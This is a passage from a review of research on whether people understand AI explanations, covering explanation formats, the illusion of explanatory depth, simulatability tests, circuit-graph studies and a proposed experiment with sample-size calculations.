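Many users can't inspect a model's full reasoning in any format. Chen and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2026 and reported that the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries of their models' reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed all of it. A graph made from a summary can't show an error that the summary omits.

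### Explanations of recommendations and predictions

Other studies compare formats for explaining why a system recommended or predicted something. These explanations are usually much simpler than a chain of reasoning, and most of the studies asked people for their opinions instead of having them look for errors.

Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, showed 66 people a recommended book with three explanations: a sentence naming similar books they had read, a graph linking books with readers in common, and a SHAP chart. The graph was the most popular, with 29 people ranking it first, but the text scored higher on what the researchers call objective understanding.

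That measure favoured the text. People rated how far they agreed, for example, that the system had recommended the book because it resembled their earlier choices. The text stated exactly that, whereas readers of the graph had to infer it from links and colours. The result shows that a sentence conveys one simple reason clearly, but not that people understood the recommendation system better. Text also did better than the graph among the 23 people who considered themselves most expert in AI. The least expert group had only 11 people, too few to establish whether beginners differ.

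*Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski et al., 2021) compared lay users with experts. Lay users preferred visual explanations but understood textual ones better. Combining the two improved their understanding compared with the visual explanation alone, which supports adding text to a visual more strongly than the reverse.

*Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* describes a later test of the same idea, in an app that makes health recommendations to people with chronic pain. The 262 participants rated the hybrid explanations higher for trust, usefulness and satisfaction than explanations in a single format, but people who enjoy demanding thinking rated the single formats more positively. The researchers measured opinions, so the ratings don't establish that people understood the recommendations better or made better decisions about their health.

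In the most recent study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven visual explanations of AI predictions, including SHAP charts and a heatmap of a circuit board, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used such charts gained the most.

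Nobody tested whether the participants understood more. The text also contained information that the charts lacked. For the circuit board, the text included the finding that heatmaps had helped inspectors raise their accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system even for someone who doesn't understand the heatmap. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. They recommend that designers of high-stakes systems also use comprehension checks and have people look for errors.

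### From written reasoning to circuit graphs

The complaints about crossing lines probably apply to circuit graphs too. The graphs in the mathematics experiment showed solutions with four to seven steps, while an ungrouped attribution graph can have hundreds of features. Showing one part at a time should help with both kinds of graph, although none of these studies isolated its effect.

The benefit on verbal problems is harder to transfer to circuit graphs. A graph of an argument may help a reader notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but the arrows in a circuit graph represent influence, not logical support. A circuit graph could still help readers catch a mistake in an accompanying text. For example, a reader who saw GPT-5's account of the S-inhibition heads beside the circuit diagram could have noticed that the arrows contradict it.

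Mislabelled features are more like the false evidence in the visual puzzles, because a reader can't detect them from the graph alone. The mislabelled addition feature, for example, would have looked plausible in a graph. A circuit graph should therefore give readers easy access to the examples behind each label, though no study here tested whether readers would use them.

Readers' knowledge is also less useful for checking circuits. Students could recalculate the length of the bathroom and find the error without knowing anything about the model. Someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is its capital can confirm that the steps in the graph lead to the right answer, but the model might have reached "Austin" another way. A clear graph or a fluent paragraph could make the two-step explanation more convincing without giving readers better evidence that it is true.

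## How can one tell whether a reader has understood a mechanism?

People often overestimate how well they understand things, especially mechanisms. Asking someone whether they have understood the Dallas circuit is therefore the simplest test, but it can be unreliable.

### Why asking readers is not enough

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood 48 things, such as how a zipper or a can opener works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. People first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. After rating the items, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. Researchers call people's initial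 overestimate of their understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People may confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Knowing the names of the parts can also create false confidence. A reader who remembers the labels "Texas" and "say Austin" may feel they understand the circuit, although each label covers many features.

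Readers rate their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it, but the new rating is still imprecise. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found in three experiments that trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings for unrelated things. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about how snow forms. Part of the drop must therefore be a general loss of confidence. To find out what a reader has misunderstood, someone has to check the reader's written explanation.

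The illusion also appears with explanations of AI. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed people 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. Colours based on SHAP values showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. A moderator supervised 40 people by video call, and another 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding of the model several times on a seven-point scale:

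| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct predictions out of eight and the online group 2.66, when guessing would give 1.86. People lowered their ratings after seeing their results, but not after taking the test. The online group ended up less confident than before they had seen any explanations. Some of that drop may be disappointment with a low score on a hard test. The study can't show whether the explanations taught people anything, because nobody took the test without seeing them.

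Readers can even give the more helpful format lower ratings. In the GRAPHIONALE experiment, people were less satisfied with graphs on the problems where graphs helped them.

### Completing a diagram

Readers may judge their own understanding better if they fill in a causal diagram, because an empty box is hard to overlook. Braumann, van de Pol and colleagues (2023), in *The role of feedback on students’ diagramming*, describe two earlier studies, from 2014 and 2019, in which students read several texts and only then completed a diagram of each. Afterwards, they were better at telling which texts they had understood well. In the 2014 study, the improvement was not reliable when students completed each diagram straight after reading. They may have filled the boxes with wording they still remembered but might later forget. Empty boxes also reveal only some gaps in understanding, since students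 often can't tell when they have filled a box incorrectly.

Braumann and colleagues tested whether showing students the correct diagram would help them judge how well they had understood a text. Their 79 participants read six short texts, each with four causal links, on topics such as Botox and the Suez Canal. After each text, they predicted how many of the four links they would get right on a test. They then did one of four tasks, made a second prediction and took the test.

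| Task after reading | Average gap between second prediction and score | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a diagram, then see the correct one | 0.68 | 3.65 |
| See the correct diagram | 0.75 | 3.23 |
| Complete a diagram | 0.98 | 3.08 |
| Find differences between two pictures | 1.02 | 2.90 |

Participants who completed a diagram and then saw the correct one judged their own understanding reliably more accurately than those who compared pictures. Most of this benefit seems to come from seeing the correct diagram, since completing one had no reliable effect on the gap between predicted and actual scores. But the correct diagram also contained the answers to the test, so someone who had just seen all four links could correctly predict a score of four without having become a better judge of their own understanding.

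These participants underestimated themselves on average, so people are not always overconfident. They had taken a practice test and were predicting their score on a similar one, whereas someone rating their "understanding" has to decide what the word means. A writer who wants readers to judge their own understanding should probably ask how many specific questions they could answer.

### What different tests can show

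Researchers can avoid self-judgement altogether by giving readers problems to solve. Each question below tests something different about the Dallas circuit:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall | Which group of features links "Dallas" to "say Austin"? |
| Predicting an output | How will the model complete the sentence if "Chicago" replaces "Dallas"? |
| Predicting the effect of removing a part | If researchers suppress the Dallas features, what happens to the features for saying a capital? |
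| Finding a planted error | What is wrong with the statement that the word "capital" activates the Texas features? |
| Transfer | What step would you expect between "Kyoto" and "yen" when the model names the currency of the country containing Kyoto? |

Readers can pass a recall test by memorising labels, and someone who has forgotten a label may still be able to reason about the circuit with the page in front of them.

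Simulatability is how well a person given an explanation can predict a model's outputs. The main weakness of testing it is that readers can sometimes predict the output without using the explanation. Anyone who knows that the capital of Illinois is Springfield can do so for the Chicago question, provided the model gets it right. A good test therefore also needs cases where the model is wrong. Even then, readers may learn to predict a model from its past answers without understanding its mechanism, much as a driver can predict that a pedal will stop the car without knowing about the brake pistons.

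Asking what would happen if a part were removed tests a reader's understanding of the mechanism more directly than asking for the output, because two explanations can predict the same output but disagree about what happens when researchers suppress a feature. Knowing facts about the subject, such as geography, doesn't help the reader answer these questions. However, researchers need to run the experiment on the model to know the right answer. A reader can also get the answer wrong because the diagram was incomplete, for example if it didn't show whether an effect requires both of two causes or only one.

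A test that asks readers to find errors is closest to what people do when they check an explanation. But readers can sometimes find an error without understanding the mechanism, just by comparing the names in a text with the boxes in a graph. The test also has to include correct statements, so that readers can't do well by rejecting everything.

Success on a transfer test is strong evidence that a reader has understood something general. Failure is harder to interpret, because an attribution graph describes how the model handles only one prompt. The model may have memorised the currency used in Kyoto instead of working it out from the country, in which case a reader who expects a "Japan" step is wrong despite reasoning well.

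*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of AI models, recommends similar tests, in which people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs or use an explanation to propose fixes for the model's errors. It also suggests having several people write explanations of the same component to see whether they agree. Agreement shows that they interpret the evidence the same way, but they may all be wrong. Several readers could easily have given the addition feature the same mistaken label, because the examples of text supported it.

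### Tests with explanations of AI predictions

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates and used two kinds of model, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. The students then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again. In the second test, students saw one case and the model's output, with or without an explanation, and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of that case.

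Earlier studies often asked people to predict the same outputs that the explanations described, so an explanation could give away the answer. Hase and Bansal tested people on separate cases. They also balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so people couldn't predict its outputs well just by knowing the correct answers.

Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which lists the inputs that mattered most to a prediction, raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. A method that shows the most similar case stored in the model raised accuracy on edited cases by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. But the results include 20 comparisons, so about one would reach statistical significance by chance even if no explanation helped. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped with the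 edited cases.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could also edit the examples and watch the predictions and explanations change. They still predicted the model's outputs only slightly better than chance, and explanations made no difference. This was true even for a linear model, which just adds up a weight for each word.

More recent work tests whether people recognise what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One person saw that three facts about an applicant had lowered the score and concluded that the applicant should increase all three. The explanation did not support this, because it showed how much each fact had contributed, not what would happen if it changed. Other explanations that did contain the answer often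 failed to correct such mistakes, and some people took them as confirmation of what they already thought.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Half saw how much each fact had contributed to a score, and half saw curves of how the score would change if one fact changed. Everyone answered ten questions, each with the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six. Before the test, some people could question a chatbot about two sample applicants. One version of the chatbot told them when the explanation could not answer their question, and the other also showed them an explanation that could.

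| Help before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, contributions | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also showed another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, which suggests that they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. With contributions, for example, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% without the chatbot to 80.4% with the fuller version. Chatbot users had also spent several more minutes on the material, which may account for some of the improvement.

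Readers could easily make the same kind of mistake with a causal graph, for instance by assuming from the arrows alone that either of two switches is enough to light a lamp. A quiz that never offers "cannot tell" as an answer would reward guessing.

A conversation can also help people use an explanation. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 60 people understood explanations of image classifiers before and after they either talked to one of two chatbots or read more about the explanations by themselves. People who used the chatbot trained for the purpose improved the most. The researchers also tested whether people could pick the best of several AI models from the explanations alone, which is closer to a practical decision than a quiz is.

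### People reading circuit explanations

At least one study has tested people on circuit explanations. For *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) built a website that shows how the language model OLMo-2 processes a prompt. One page has a circuit graph with text written by another AI model. Two other pages show which words in the prompt mattered most and what kind of task OLMo-2 seems to be doing.

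Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the website for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Those with little experience of language models got 95% right, those with some experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. Experience was not significantly correlated with scores, so Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the website reduced barriers for beginners.

These scores are weak evidence that the students understood the circuits. Almost everyone got almost everything right, so the questions could not separate good understanding from partial understanding. The scores also don't show how many questions students could have answered from general knowledge, or whether they needed both the graph and the text. The correlation with experience was 0.30, but with only 18 people it would have had to be about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so experience may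 well matter.

The accompanying text mostly matched the graphs. Software confirmed 297 of the 308 claims it checked from the circuit explanations. But the same AI model that wrote the text also helped check it, and text that matches the graph can still be wrong about OLMo-2.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use software instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* evaluates automatically written explanations by comparing them with six circuit analyses published by human researchers. This measures agreement with experts, not whether a reader would understand the explanation. Researchers can also use a language model in place of a human reader. Arora and colleagues score a label by how well a language model can use it to predict a group's activity.

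Some evidence suggests that software can predict which explanations will help people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms, simpler than today's language models, to do a task using the same information that people would receive. The researchers also recruited 80 people for each of two tasks, with 20 for each type of explanation. People practised on 15 cases with feedback, then judged 15 more without it. The algorithms did better with the explanations that helped people than with those that didn't. This supports using such algorithms to shortlist explanations, but not to estimate how many people will get a question right.

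Language models are likely to be especially misleading as stand-ins for human readers when we compare a graph with a text. Larkin and Simon's account of search and recognition concerns people looking at a page, but a language model can receive the graph as a list of links, in which no lines cross and no label is too small to read. If it does equally well with the list and a paragraph, we learn little about how well a person would understand a drawing. A language model may also have read about the circuit during training, and it won't get bored and give up on a graph with a thousand nodes, as a person might.

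Language models are useful for checking a test before people take it. If a capable model can't answer a question from the full explanation, the explanation may not contain the answer. If it can answer without the explanation, the question may be testing general knowledge. Researchers could also give the same questions to language models and a sample of people, and check whether the same explanation formats do best for both.

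### An experiment with circuits

A better test would compare five groups of people. The first would see a circuit as a graph, the second as a narrative, and the third as both. The fourth would see only the prompt, the model's answer and the names of the feature groups, so that they could understand the questions. The fifth would see a plausible but wrong circuit, as both a graph and a narrative. For the Dallas prompt, the right and wrong circuits could differ by a single arrow:

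```
Right:
Dallas ---> Texas -----------+
                             +---> say Austin
capital --> say a capital ---+

Wrong:
Dallas ---> Texas ---+
                     +---> say a capital ---> say Austin
capital -------------+
```

The main question for readers could be what happens to the features for saying a capital when researchers suppress the Dallas features. A reader who had the wrong circuit in mind would expect them to become less active, but in the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku they barely changed. Asking what happens to "Austin" would be less useful, because it should become less likely under either circuit.

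If people shown the wrong circuit did as well as people shown the right one, the question would not measure what they had learned from the explanation. If they did worse than people given no explanation, they would probably have understood the wrong circuit and believed it.

The narrative and the graph would have to contain the same links, so the narrative should state that the Texas features and the features for saying a capital both contribute to "Austin" and that neither activates the other. Participants should all have the same time and keep the explanation in view, since the aim is to test reasoning, not memory. Some questions should have "cannot tell" as the right answer, and participants should rate their confidence so that researchers can compare it with their accuracy.

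The right answers have to come from experiments on the model. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions in four subject areas and compared their groups of features with random features and with features that had similar influence on the output. The second comparison suggests that researchers could make a convincing wrong circuit for other prompts by choosing features that matter about as much to the answer but play a different role.

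The number of people needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 70% of people answer the main question correctly with one format and 85% with another. The average is 77.5%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.775 × 0.225) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² / (0.85 − 0.70)²

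n = (1.157 + 0.488)² / 0.0225 ≈ 120.3

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Rounding up gives 121 people per group, or 605 for all five. If the researchers want to compare the graph, the narrative and the combination with each other, they should use a stricter level for each of the three comparisons. Dividing the 5% by three raises the number to 161 per group, or 805 in total.

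Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. In the experiment on school mathematics, for example, scores for interactive graphs and interactive text differed by only 5 points. Detecting a difference between 80% and 85% on one question would take about 900 people per group.

Asking more questions reduces these numbers. If each person answers eight equally hard questions, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 121 falls to about 37:

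121 × (1 + 7 × 0.2) / 8 ≈ 36.3

That calculation treats the eight questions as the only ones of interest. If they all concern Dallas, the result might depend on something specific to that circuit, such as how few steps it has. The questions should therefore cover several circuits, including some with many branches and some in which the model gives the wrong answer.
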